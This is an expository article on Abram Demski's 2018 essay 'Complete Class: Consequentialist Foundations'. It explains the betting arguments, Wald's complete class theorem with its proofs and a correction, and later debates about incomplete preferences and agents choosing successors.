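# Abram Demski's "Complete Class: Consequentialist Foundations"

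## The post and its objection to betting arguments

*Complete Class: Consequentialist Foundations* is an essay on the foundations of decision theory by Abram Demski, published on 11 July 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. At the time, Demski worked on the theory of idealized agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The essay concerns the standard claim that a rational agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and acts to maximize expected utility. Demski argues that the best support for this claim comes from complete class theorems, a family of results from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory. In the simplest case, if no available alternative to a way of acting does better in every possible situation, that way of acting has the highest expected utility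 under some assignment of probabilities. Demski also applies the same mathematics to group decisions.

The essay is the third in a series and mainly aims to understand the case for existing decision theory well enough to find its weakest assumptions and see what happens without them. Demski also argues that if arguments for rationality give people real reasons to be rational, they ought to help in teaching it. An argument for following decision theory should therefore show directly why doing so matters to whoever is deciding. "Consequentialist" in the title refers to this requirement, not to the ethical theory of the same name.

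### Worlds, policies and dominance

Suppose someone leaving home must decide whether to carry an umbrella. There are two *worlds*, or ways things might be in every respect that matters to the decision. In one it rains, and in the other it stays dry. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a utility of 6 in the rain and 8 in dry weather, when it is only a nuisance, while going without has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 in dry weather. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability of each world. If the probability of rain is 0.3, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and going without has 7.0. Going without is better if the probability of rain is below 0.25.

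A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. Suppose the forecast announces rain on 80% of rainy days and on 20% of dry ones. Someone who carries the umbrella exactly when the forecast announces rain averages 4.8 on rainy days and 9.6 on dry ones. Someone who does the opposite averages 1.2 and 8.4. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The first policy here dominates the second, so we can see that the second is a mistake without assigning a probability to rain.

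Dominance leaves many choices undecided. Always carrying the umbrella gives 6 in rain and 8 when it's dry, never carrying it gives 0 and 10, and neither policy dominates the other. Someone can use expected utility to choose between them only if they have a probability of rain. A foundation for decision theory has to explain where that probability comes from and why anyone should use it to average the utilities.

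### The older arguments and their circle

The best-known argument for expected utility dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) considered preferences over lotteries, each of which yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. They imposed four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
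- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with some chance of A, and otherwise C, to the same lottery with B in A's place.

They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Preferences over lotteries also fix the size of the utilities. If cake has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, a person who finds a sure cup of coffee exactly as good as a 70% chance of cake gives coffee a utility of 0.7.

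The Dutch book argument is that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability would accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss. For example, someone might be 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it will not. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. She has then spent $1.20 and will collect one dollar whatever the weather.

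The money pump does the same for preferences. Someone prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla, and vanilla to strawberry. Starting with vanilla, she pays a penny to swap it for chocolate, another to swap that for strawberry, and a third to get the vanilla back. A trader can repeat this until she runs out of money.

Demski pointed out in 2017, in the first post of the series, that these arguments are circular when combined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive expected utility from lotteries whose probabilities already obey the usual laws. The Dutch book argument derives those laws by assuming an agent who prices bets by expected utility, so neither argument would convince someone who doubts both expected utility and the laws of probability. Leonard Savage had derived probability and utility together from one set of axioms in 1954, but this leaves open why anyone should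 accept his axioms.

### The attempt of 2017

In that first post Demski ranked axioms by what happens to an agent who breaks them. Breaking the best ones brings a penalty, such as a sure loss of money. Others merely seem right on reflection. The weakest are "structural" axioms, which theorists adopt because their proofs require them. Of the four VNM axioms, only transitivity came with a penalty. Demski rated independence as intuitively strong, and completeness and continuity as structural.

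Demski suspected that there was a better argument for independence, and a commenter supplied an example. Suppose a diner prefers cake to fruit, but prefers a coin flip between fruit and nothing to a coin flip between cake and nothing. A genie charges her a penny for the fruit flip. If the coin lands on fruit, the genie offers her cake instead for another penny, and she accepts. She ends up with what the cake flip would have given her for free, but has paid a penny or two.

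In the next post, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski tried to derive the whole theory from penalties of this kind. The agent has preferences about which propositions are true. Demski adds "totally imaginary objects" called money and contracts, where a contract pays a fixed sum if a given proposition turns out true. A bookie gives the agent something to hold, offers a series of swaps, and then tests propositions so that the contracts pay out. The bookie has a *generalized Dutch book* if the agent never ends up better off than it would by refusing every swap, and ends up worse off in at least one case.

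The value the agent puts on a one-dollar contract now serves as its probability for the proposition, and the laws of probability follow one by one. If A and B cannot both be true, a contract on "A or B" pays exactly what separate contracts on A and on B pay together. An agent who values the package differently from its parts will pay a fee to swap one for the other, for no gain. An agent who gives probability zero to something possible will give up a one-dollar contract on it for free, and loses a dollar if it happens. Demski used similar games to derive transitivity, and then expected utility in the form due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, where the value of "A or B" is the average of the values of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. He also proved the converse, that an agent with preferences of this form can answer the bookie's offers in a way that always avoids a generalized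 Dutch book.

Unlike the textbook theory, the result does not assume the continuity axiom, so an agent may rank health infinitely far above chocolate and still care about chocolate. To represent such an agent, Demski allowed probabilities and utilities to be *nonstandard* numbers, which include infinite quantities and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive fraction). The imaginary money must also come in nonstandard amounts, because Demski wanted every preference to be worth some small payment and to have a price, and ordinary dollar amounts cannot meet both conditions for this agent.

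The project had more or less worked, but Demski was unhappy with it. He had hoped for a substantially broader decision theory, and allowing nonstandard numbers broadened it only slightly. He had also adjusted his long list of assumptions about money to make the proofs work, and he wondered whether a few different definitions would have produced a significantly different theory. The agent in the game decides on each swap as if it had forgotten the earlier ones, whereas a real agent might notice the money pump and stop trading. Above all, it was unclear why losing an imaginary game should lead anyone to change a real preference. Demski considered whether the argument was meant for the agent's designer instead, but saw no clear reason why a designer should pay special attention to these games either.

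### What is wrong with a hypothetical loss

By the time of *Complete Class* this unease had become a firm objection. The woman with the two 60% beliefs loses her 20 cents only if a bookie turns up and she buys both tickets. If no bookie is coming, the loss is not a consequence of anything she does. Many philosophers have argued that the Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in belief, and Demski came to agree. But then it no longer works as an argument from consequences, which is what he was looking for. Also, many people are sure of things they would never bet on, so belief is different from willingness to bet, just as preference is different from willingness to pay.

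Some agents, such as traders in a market, may meet real exploiters and have a reason to guard against them. Those exploiters then belong in the description of the agent's actual decision. Guarding against them is a much weaker requirement than being immune to every conceivable bookie.

Demski still considers betting arguments useful. Offering people bets, even hypothetical ones, may be what first persuades them to put numbers on their beliefs. Money pumps can also matter in practice because the agent may lose time, as when someone who keeps switching between three flavours of ice cream never gets any. But he objects that, on close examination, a money pump works only if the agent fails to notice what it loses by cycling, so the set-up has excluded that loss from the considerations that could affect the choice.

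Dominance suggests a friendlier way to correct someone. To convince the contrarian with the umbrella, it is enough to offer him a policy that does better in both rain and dry weather. Demski describes this as pointing out irrationality by helping the irrational agent, whereas Dutch books and money pumps exploit it. The help is an option the agent really has in the decision it really faces. In 2018, Demski was working with co-authors on a fuller account.

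### Manski's actualism

The economist Charles Manski had already built a position on that last point in *Actualist rationality* (2011), which held that advice about decisions should promote welfare in the choice the decision maker actually faces. The working paper behind the article, *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), contrasts this view with the tradition of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage. Their axioms require consistency across a huge range of hypothetical choices, and Manski asks why a person with one real choice to make should care about that. He notes that Savage himself admitted "I cannot say much" about why consistency is desirable.

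Manski keeps only dominance. When an agent knows only which worlds are possible, Manski rules out dominated actions and nothing else. When the agent also has probabilities, Manski adds *stochastic* dominance. One action stochastically dominates another if its chance of ending at or below a given level of welfare is no greater at any level and smaller at some level.

Manski's running example is a farmer who can plant corn, plant soy or leave the land fallow. Either crop costs 1 to grow. Corn yields between 0 and 1 units and soy between 0.5 and 1, with all amounts in each range equally likely. The farmer knows only that corn will sell for between 2 and 4 per unit and soy for between 2 and 3. Soy never loses money, even at the lowest price, so leaving the land fallow is a mistake. Corn may lose as much as 1 but may also earn up to 3, while soy can earn at most 2. Manski concludes that the farmer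 can rationally plant either crop. The farmer may choose by expected utility, but he might just as well maximize his median profit. Manski sees no compelling reason to give expected utility a special status.

Even transitivity becomes optional. Suppose the farmer has three fields. He can plant corn or soy in the first, plant soy or leave the land fallow in the second, and plant corn or leave the land fallow in the third. In one world, a field of corn earns 2 and a field of soy loses 1. In the other, these figures are reversed. Fallow land earns nothing in either. If he picks corn over soy, soy over fallow, and fallow over corn, his choices are circular, but they guarantee him a total profit of 1. The reverse cycle also guarantees 1, while every other plan earns nothing or loses money in one of the worlds. Manski regards the victim of the money pump as "strangely memoriless and myopic". If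 she knew that all three swaps were coming, she would treat them as a single choice and decline to pay three pennies for what she already had. Demski had raised much the same worry about his own bookie games.

Demski says that his position has much in common with Manski's. Both hold that reasons should come from the decision at hand, and that dominance supplies such a reason. They disagree about Wald's theorems, which, by Demski's account, Manski dismisses as yet another bad argument. Demski thinks they answer Manski's concerns "almost precisely". The theorems start from dominance among the policies actually available and don't rely on a hypothetical bookie.

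*Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2023) uses Wald's framework throughout for decisions based on sample data. Manski explains that Wald scored a policy in each world by its average result. Manski mostly prefers to pick the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best achievable result is smallest. This rule doesn't require assigning probabilities to the worlds.

The three fields show why the averaging matters. Suppose the farmer tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans. Corn, soy, corn earns 3 in the world that favours corn and 0 in the other, while soy, soy, corn earns 0 in the first world and 3 in the second. The toss averages 1.5 in both worlds. If average profit is the right measure of how well he does in a world, the toss dominates the circular plan, which guarantees 1, and by Manski's own principle he should drop that plan. A farmer who would rather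 have 1 for certain than an even chance of 3 or nothing has no such reason to switch.

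## The basic theorem, its proof and a correction

Abraham Wald treated statistics as a kind of decision-making, in which the worlds are the probability distributions that might have produced the data. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, based the theory on assumptions weak enough to cover most statistical problems then in the literature. Rojo (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, quotes a passage from Wald's 1950 book in which Wald credits the statistician Erich Lehmann with the concept of a complete class.

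### Policies as lists of numbers

*Complete Class* keeps to problems with finitely many worlds, observations and actions. A *likelihood function* F gives the probability F(x|θ) of each observation x in each world θ. In the umbrella example, it gives a forecast of rain a probability of 0.8 on rainy days and 0.2 on dry ones. Write u(θ, a) for the utility of action a in world θ. A policy d takes the action d(x) after the observation x, so its expected utility in world θ is

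v(θ) = Σₓ F(x|θ) u(θ, d(x)).

The theorem uses nothing about a policy except these numbers, one for each world. With rain first and dry weather second, always carrying the umbrella becomes (6, 8), never carrying it (0, 10), following the forecast (4.8, 9.6) and defying it (1.2, 8.4). Two actions and two observations allow no other policies except *mixed policies*, which choose among these four at random with fixed probabilities. The list for a mixed policy is the weighted average of the lists that go into it. (At this stage Demski takes both the utilities and the random mixing for granted.)

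The four unmixed policies are points on a graph with one axis for each world, and the mixed policies fill in the space between them. With two worlds, the result is a *convex* polygon, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays within it.

A policy is *admissible* if no available policy, mixed or unmixed, dominates it. A *prior* π assigns a probability π(θ) to each world θ before the agent observes anything. A prior is *non-dogmatic* if it gives every world a probability above zero. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* under a prior if no available policy has a higher expected utility Σ_θ π(θ) v(θ).

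This last definition ranks whole policies, chosen in advance, and doesn't mention changing one's mind after an observation. But it leads to the same behaviour. Written out in full, the quantity to maximize is

Σₓ Σ_θ π(θ) F(x|θ) u(θ, d(x)).

Each observation x contributes a term that depends only on the action taken after x, so the agent can maximize the terms one at a time. By Bayes' theorem, the weights π(θ)F(x|θ) are proportional to the probabilities of the worlds given x. Rougier (2015) calls this result "astounding" in the lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory* because it turns a search through all possible policies into a series of small, separate choices. If the prior probability of rain is 0.3, a forecast of rain raises it to about 0.63 and a dry forecast lowers it to about 0.10. Carrying the umbrella is better when the probability of rain is above 0.25, so the Bayes-optimal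 policy is to carry it only when the forecast is for rain. This policy has an expected utility of 8.16, compared with 7.4 for always carrying the umbrella.

A set of policies is a *complete class* if every policy outside the set is dominated by some policy inside it, so anyone looking for a good policy can ignore those outside. The set of all policies is trivially a complete class, so a complete class can contain many bad policies. With finitely many actions and observations, the admissible policies form the smallest complete class. A theorem can therefore describe the admissible policies directly, and Demski admits that bringing in complete classes is "a bit silly" here, but he defines them because the theorems are named after them.

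The notion of a complete class is more useful in infinite problems. A set of course notes, *Decision Theory* (2003), has an exercise in which an action is any positive number a and the loss is 1/a. A larger number always has a smaller loss, so no action is admissible, but the positive whole numbers still form a complete class.

### An action that no prior favours

Demski's main example has two worlds, no observations and three actions, with utilities (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other actions dominates (2, 2), since each is worse in one world. A cautious person might even prefer (2, 2), because it guarantees more than the others.

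However, (2, 2) does not maximize expected utility under any prior. If p is the probability of the first world, then (2, 2) has expected utility 2, (1, 10) has 10 − 9p, and (10, 1) has 1 + 9p. The last two add up to 11, so the larger is at least 5.5.

If dominance permits an action that no prior recommends, it can't be equivalent to expected utility. Allowing mixed policies rules out such actions. For example, tossing a fair coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1) has an expected utility of 5.5 in each world, so it dominates (2, 2). Any mixture of the two that gives (10, 1) a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 also dominates (2, 2).

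Rougier points out that an admissible policy need not dominate an inadmissible one. For example, the action (1, 10) is admissible, but someone who switches to it from (2, 2) loses a unit of utility if the first world is the real one. To help the person who chose (2, 2), Demski has to name a policy that beats it in both worlds.

We can also read a prior off the graph. The points (1, 10) and (10, 1) lie on the line x + y = 11, where x is the utility in the first world and y the utility in the second. No available policy lies above this line. Dividing both sides by 2 gives ½x + ½y = 5.5, and the left side is the expected utility under a prior of (½, ½). Under that prior, every mixture of the two actions does equally well and no policy does better. The corners are Bayes-optimal under other priors too, because a line through a corner can tilt without cutting into the polygon. For example, (1,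 10) is Bayes-optimal whenever the first world has probability ½ or less.

### The proof in both directions

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a policy with the list v is Bayes-optimal under a non-dogmatic prior π, and a policy with the list v′ dominates it. Then π(θ)v′(θ) is at least as large as π(θ)v(θ) in every world and larger in at least one, because π gives every world a positive probability. Summing these products over the worlds gives the second policy a higher expected utility than the first. This contradicts the assumption that the first is Bayes-optimal, so no policy dominates it.

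For the other direction, we start with an admissible policy and must find a prior. Let s be the policy's list, S the set of lists that available policies achieve, and Q the set of all lists that dominate s, achievable or not. With two worlds, Q is the quadrant above and to the right of s, without s itself. Because s is admissible, S and Q have no point in common, and both are convex.

By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can always separate two such sets. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a *hyperplane* in general. In symbols, there are weights w(θ), not all zero, and a number c such that Σ_θ w(θ)x(θ) ≤ c for every list x in S, and Σ_θ w(θ)q(θ) ≥ c for every list q in Q.

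None of the weights can be negative. If the weight for some world were negative, lists in Q with a large enough utility in that world would have a weighted total below c. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights therefore gives a prior. The list s belongs to S, so its weighted total is at most c. Q contains lists arbitrarily close to s, so the total is also at least c. It therefore equals c, the largest total in S, so the admissible policy is Bayes-optimal under this prior.

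### Taylor's coin

The post originally made the stronger claim that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal under some *non-dogmatic* prior. Jessica Taylor gave a counterexample in the comments. A forecaster states a probability p that a coin will land heads and receives a penalty equal to the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. (Her comment swaps the two formulas.) The policy of always saying 0 incurs no penalty if the coin lands tails, while every other forecast, and every mixture that includes one, incurs some. No policy dominates it, so it is admissible.

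If the forecaster gives heads a prior probability h above zero, the expected penalty for forecasting p is h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p², which is smallest when p equals h. Always forecasting 0 is therefore Bayes-optimal only for someone who is certain of tails.

The trouble is that a small hedge reduces the penalty for heads far more than it increases the penalty for tails. Raising the forecast from 0 to 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.0199 if the coin lands heads and adds only 0.0001 if it lands tails, a ratio of 199 to 1. Raising it to only 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,999 to 1, and the ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks. So if the forecaster gives heads any positive probability, however small, a small enough increase from 0 lowers the expected penalty. On the graph, the edge of the available set is a curve that levels off at the forecast of 0. The only line that touches the set there without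 cutting into it is parallel to an axis, and the corresponding prior gives heads zero weight.

Taylor suspected that this was the flaw in the proof, and Demski agreed. He had assumed strict inequalities, but the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees only weak ones ("at most" and "at least"). He thought the original claim might hold with finitely many actions, but he didn't know how to prove it. His edited theorem is that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal under *some* prior.

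The edited version is still too strong. If we add a fourth action worth (10, 0) to the three above, the action (10, 1) dominates it. But someone who is certain of the first world expects a utility of 10 from both, the highest available, so (10, 0) is Bayes-optimal under that prior. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, describe the same problem in welfare economics, where the axes stand for people and a planner who gives one person no weight may choose an outcome that needlessly hurts that person. The proof above supports only one half of Demski's edited statement, namely that every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

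### Finitely many actions

The original claim is true when there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions. We can prove it with *linear programming*, a method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities.

Let v₁, …, vₘ be the lists of the unmixed policies, and let s be the list of an admissible policy. Try to improve on it by choosing mixing probabilities λ₁, …, λₘ and a gain g(θ) ≥ 0 for each world, such that

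Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ(θ) = s(θ) + g(θ) for every world θ,

and make the total gain Σ_θ g(θ) as large as possible. Some policy achieves s, so a total gain of 0 is possible. A positive total would mean that a mixture dominates s, so 0 is also the maximum.

Every maximization problem of this kind has a partner, its *dual*, which is a minimization problem. The duality theorem states that if the first problem has a largest value, the dual has a smallest value and the two are equal. The dual here is to find a weight w(θ) for each world and a number t such that

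w(θ) ≥ 1 for every θ, and Σ_θ w(θ)vᵢ(θ) ≤ t for every i,

and to make t − Σ_θ w(θ)s(θ) as small as possible. By the theorem, some choice of weights brings this down to exactly 0. Then t is the weighted total of s, and no unmixed policy has a higher one. Nor does any mixed policy, since its total is an average of theirs. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a prior under which s is Bayes-optimal. Every weight was at least 1, so this prior is non-dogmatic.

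For the action (10, 1) in Demski's example, the second proof rules out a prior that the hyperplane proof allows. A vertical line through (10, 1) separates the available lists from the better ones, and it gives a prior that assigns probability 1 to the first world. The dual excludes this line by requiring a weight of at least 1 on each world. Weights of 3 and 1, for example, meet this requirement and give a prior of (¾, ¼). The expected utility of (10, 1) is then 7.75, against 3.25 for (1, 10) and 2 for (2, 2).

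The same thing happens to Taylor's forecaster if she may only name whole percentages. Her smallest forecast above 0 is then 0.01, which does worse in expectation than 0 if her probability of heads is below 0.005. So always saying 0 is Bayes-optimal under some non-dogmatic priors. A finer scale requires a prior closer to certainty, and if she may name any number, no non-dogmatic prior makes always saying 0 optimal.

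Statistics texts also contain errors on this point. Rougier states the finite theorem correctly, with a strictly positive prior, but the proof takes an arbitrary hyperplane and argues in a footnote that all its weights must be positive. The vertical line through (10, 1) is a counterexample to that step. In a later version of the notes, also called *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2017) assumes only that the number of worlds is finite. Taylor's coin is a counterexample to that form of the theorem.

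Che and colleagues prove the equivalence by a different method for every *polyhedron*, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. They also show how to derive it from a 1953 theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. Bitran and Magnanti restate that theorem in *The Structure of Admissible Points with Respect to Cone Dominance* (1977) as saying that every admissible point of a closed, bounded, convex set is a limit of points that are optimal under strictly positive weights. Those optimal points make up whole faces of the set. A polyhedron has only finitely many faces, and each contains its own boundary, so any limit of these points lies on one of the same faces and is also optimal under strictly positive weights.

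### Infinite problems

When there are infinitely many actions, taking limits brings in policies like Taylor's, since always saying 0 is the limit of forecasting 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. But with three or more worlds, it can also bring in dominated policies. In an example that Che and colleagues adapt from the 1953 paper, a sequence of points, each optimal under positive weights, approaches (0, 1, 0) even though (0, 1, 1) is available. Che and colleagues also give an exact condition, which is that a policy is admissible if and only if it remains after a finite series of maximizations in which each new set of weights breaks the ties left by the last, and the final weights are all positive. Always saying 0 meets this condition because it is the only policy left after a first round that puts all the weight on tails.

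The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and the penalty is the squared error of the estimate. Reporting the measurement x is admissible, but no prior makes it Bayes-optimal. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance T, the best estimate is xT/(T + 1), which approaches x only as T grows without limit. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that in problems with infinitely many worlds, admissible policies are in general not Bayes-optimal. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the equivalence for every decision problem by allowing priors that give some worlds infinitesimal probability. Demski leaves infinite problems out of the post and says that the justification for Bayesianism is weaker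 for them.

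## What the argument assumes and what it leaves open

Even in finite problems, where the theorem holds, the argument assumes that the agent has a likelihood function, can mix policies with known probabilities, and has a numerical utility for every action in every world. Demski spends part of *Complete Class* trying to remove these assumptions, because an argument for using probabilities shouldn't begin by supposing that the agent already has some.

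### Putting the observation inside the world

Demski removes the likelihoods by treating the observation as part of the world. Suppose a thermometer sometimes reads one degree when the true temperature is zero. Two worlds replace the error rate, one where the temperature is zero and the reading is one, and another where both are zero. Each world determines what the agent will observe, so every likelihood is 0 or 1 and the old proof still works.

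The umbrella example then has four worlds instead of two, with these utilities:

| World | Follow the forecast | Defy the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, after a forecast of rain | 6 | 0 |
| Rain, after a dry forecast | 0 | 6 |
| Dry, after a forecast of rain | 8 | 10 |
| Dry, after a dry forecast | 10 | 8 |

When the likelihoods made the forecast 80% reliable, following it dominated defying it. Without that assumption, each of these two policies does better in two of the four worlds, and defying the forecast is even Bayes-optimal under some non-dogmatic priors. One such prior gives probability 0.4 to each world where the forecast is wrong and 0.1 to each world where it is right. Defying the forecast then has an expected utility of 7.2, against 7 for always carrying the umbrella, 5 for never carrying it and 4.8 for following the forecast. So no policy dominates the contrarian's any longer.

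The theorem no longer constrains learning at all. An agent can hold any beliefs about the weather after each forecast, and some prior over the four worlds will yield exactly those beliefs when updated by Bayes' theorem. We can construct such a prior by giving each forecast a positive probability and multiplying it by the probabilities the agent assigns to the weather after that forecast.

In an older discussion on LessWrong, a commenter gave an extreme example of this, in which an agent receives a stream of inputs and responds with outputs. Any rule for choosing the outputs, however foolish, maximizes expected utility under some prior. In one such prior, the universe ends after N steps with probability 2⁻ᴺ, and the agent then gets a bonus if its last output was the one the rule prescribes. The commenter concluded that the theorem isn't very interesting unless there are few possible worlds,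 and that people who argue for expected utility usually want a stronger result.

Demski says elsewhere in the post that realistic agents have further reasons to spread their probabilities as widely as possible, but that doesn't help here. If each of the four worlds has a probability of ¼, the probability of rain is ½ after either forecast, so the agent learns nothing about rain from the forecast. The forecast is informative only if the agent thinks right forecasts are more probable than wrong ones, and the likelihood function previously supplied that information.

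### Putting the coin inside the world

Mixed policies are harder to do without, because they make the set of available lists convex. Demski first assumes only that the agent ranks the policies within each world, including the mixed ones. If the ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, the VNM theorem supplies the utilities. Jessica Taylor objected in the comments that preferences over lotteries already involve probabilities. Demski replied that he gets rid of those probabilities a few paragraphs later, and edited the post to make the order clearer.

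To do so, he puts the coin inside the world too. Each world splits into sub-worlds in which the coin lands differently, and a mixed policy becomes an ordinary policy that depends on the coin. Demski argues that the independence axiom now follows from admissibility. The diner in the earlier example prefers cake to fruit, but the fruit flip to the cake flip. Both flips give her nothing on tails, but the cake flip gives her something she likes better on heads, so it dominates the fruit flip.

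This reasoning assumes she has a preference about the heads sub-world that doesn't depend on what happens on tails. If going without hurts more after missing a chance of cake than after missing a chance of fruit, the two tails sub-worlds are not equally good for her.

The presupposition matters even more when the prizes are gambles. Suppose someone scores a gamble by averaging its mean and its worst result. She prefers a sure 4, which scores 4, to a coin flip between 10 and 0, which scores 2.5. Now suppose she gets her choice only if an earlier coin lands heads, and otherwise gets 0. The first option is now a one-in-two chance of 4, which scores 1, and the second is a one-in-four chance of 10, which scores 1.25. Her preference reverses, which violates independence. Yet across the four ways the two coins can land, the options yield (4, 4, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 0), so neither dominates the other.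 The first dominates only if "the earlier coin lands heads" counts as a world with its own ranking of gambles. A commenter later asked Demski to elaborate on the derivation of independence, and got no reply.

To do without the continuity axiom, Demski relies on a theorem by the mathematician Marcus Pivato. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, considers an infinite set of positions, each of which receives an outcome. For Demski's purposes the positions are sub-worlds. Suppose the agent can compare any two policies whose outcomes differ in only finitely many sub-worlds, and its preferences meet two conditions:

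- *Separability*: if two policies have the same outcomes in some sub-worlds, the preference between them depends only on the other sub-worlds.
- *Permutation invariance*: rearranging the outcomes among finitely many sub-worlds leaves a policy exactly as good as before.

Then there is a utility function u such that, if two policies differ in only finitely many sub-worlds, the one with outcomes xᵢ is at least as good as the one with outcomes yᵢ exactly when Σᵢ [u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)] ≥ 0. The values of u may be infinitely far apart, so the result doesn't require the VNM continuity axiom.

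Both conditions reintroduce familiar assumptions. Pivato equates separability with the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's central axioms, and notes that it excludes theories in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. This rules out the scoring rule that mixes the mean and the worst result. In choices under uncertainty, permutation invariance means that the agent regards all the sub-worlds as equally likely, so the coin's probabilities remain as a symmetry in the agent's preferences. This is still progress, because the agent no longer needs to start with numerical probabilities.

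The theorem also doesn't cover policies that change the outcome in infinitely many sub-worlds. If each sub-world is an endless sequence of tosses, a policy that depends on the first toss does this. Pivato has a second theorem for such cases, but it requires a weak continuity condition of its own.

Among Demski's actions (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), a fair coin toss between the last two dominates (2, 2) when the coin is outside the world. If the coin is part of the world, there are four sub-worlds. The toss yields 10 in two of them and 1 in the other two, while (2, 2) yields 2 in all four, so the toss no longer dominates (2, 2). That makes (2, 2) admissible again, although there is still no prior under which it maximizes expected utility.

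To close this gap, the agent must prefer an even chance of 10 or 1 to a sure 2 within each world. If the numbers are VNM utilities, it has this preference by definition. But then the argument relies on an attitude to coin flips that the agent already had. Pivato's conditions don't guarantee this attitude. His first example of a ranking that meets them is *leximin*, which compares the worst results first and moves on to the next-worst only to break ties. An agent that ranks coin flips this way prefers the sure 2 to the toss in both worlds. It still maximizes expected utility in Demski's extended sense, but with utilities on which the step from 1 to 2 counts infinitely more than the step from 2 to 10.

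The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who drew on Demski's post for a 2022 series of essays on expected utility, observes that the theorem is about not throwing away *expected* utility. He suspects that this reliance on expected utility is hard to avoid, since the proof depends on convexity. He also thinks that nearly everyone is willing to use ordinary probabilities for coins and urns. If someone does so and also values coin flips by expected utility, the theorem extends the same treatment to rain and everything else, which is a substantial result but depends on those two starting assumptions.

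In 2018 Demski called his treatment a brief sketch and said a detailed write-up was in progress. *Complete Class* still included that sentence in August 2026, and none of the later posts listed as linking to it had a title suggesting that it was the write-up.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

A theorem can assign utilities to outcomes only if the agent can compare them, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley stressed in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often claimed that, according to certain theorems, any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and argued that none of them shows this. The complete class theorem does at least concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

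Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent has to choose something, because an agent may lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No single number for the album can represent it, because that number would have to equal both the value of the egg and the higher value of the egg with a dollar.

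Someone with a gap in her preferences could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. She can avoid this with Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she has given up the egg with the dollar, she keeps the album rather than take the egg alone. If she knows what trades are coming, can predict her own later choices and has transitive strict preferences, this policy never makes her act against a preference, so she can avoid dominated strategies without completing her preferences.

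When she makes a single choice between the egg and the album, some utilities will fit whatever she does, and Demski asks for reasons only in the decision at hand. But his theorem requires the utilities at the start, and her preferences don't determine them.

One commenter on Thornley's post found completeness quite reasonable and challenged him to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that lacks it and doesn't seem foolish. Another pointed out that every theorem has premises and that a plain English summary will leave some out. This commenter also had doubts about completeness, so the dispute with Thornley was mostly about whether earlier writers had made an error.

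A more substantial reply, from the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents?*, is that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. Suppose there is an even chance that the woman will hold the egg and be offered the album plus a dollar, or hold the album and be offered the egg plus a dollar. If she refuses whichever offer she gets, she has an even chance of ending up with the egg or the album. If she commits in advance to accepting it, she has the same chances and also gets a dollar. She then acts as if she preferred the album with a dollar to the egg, and the egg with a dollar to the album.

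The gain appears only when she compares the two lotteries as wholes. In each single situation, she swaps one thing for another that she doesn't prefer, so accepting does not dominate refusing. An argument of this kind for completeness therefore needs probabilities for the offers and a principle stronger than admissibility.

### Choosing a successor

A LessWrong post of April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, faults the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function at the outset, and proves a different theorem that doesn't. A *scenario* in this theorem is an ordered list of lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, with one lottery for each action. The agent may choose its action at random. It must satisfy two axioms:

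- *Consequentialism*: the agent's choice depends only on the list of lotteries. An agent that always takes the first action satisfies this, as does one that gives each outcome a number and aims for an average as close as possible to 12.
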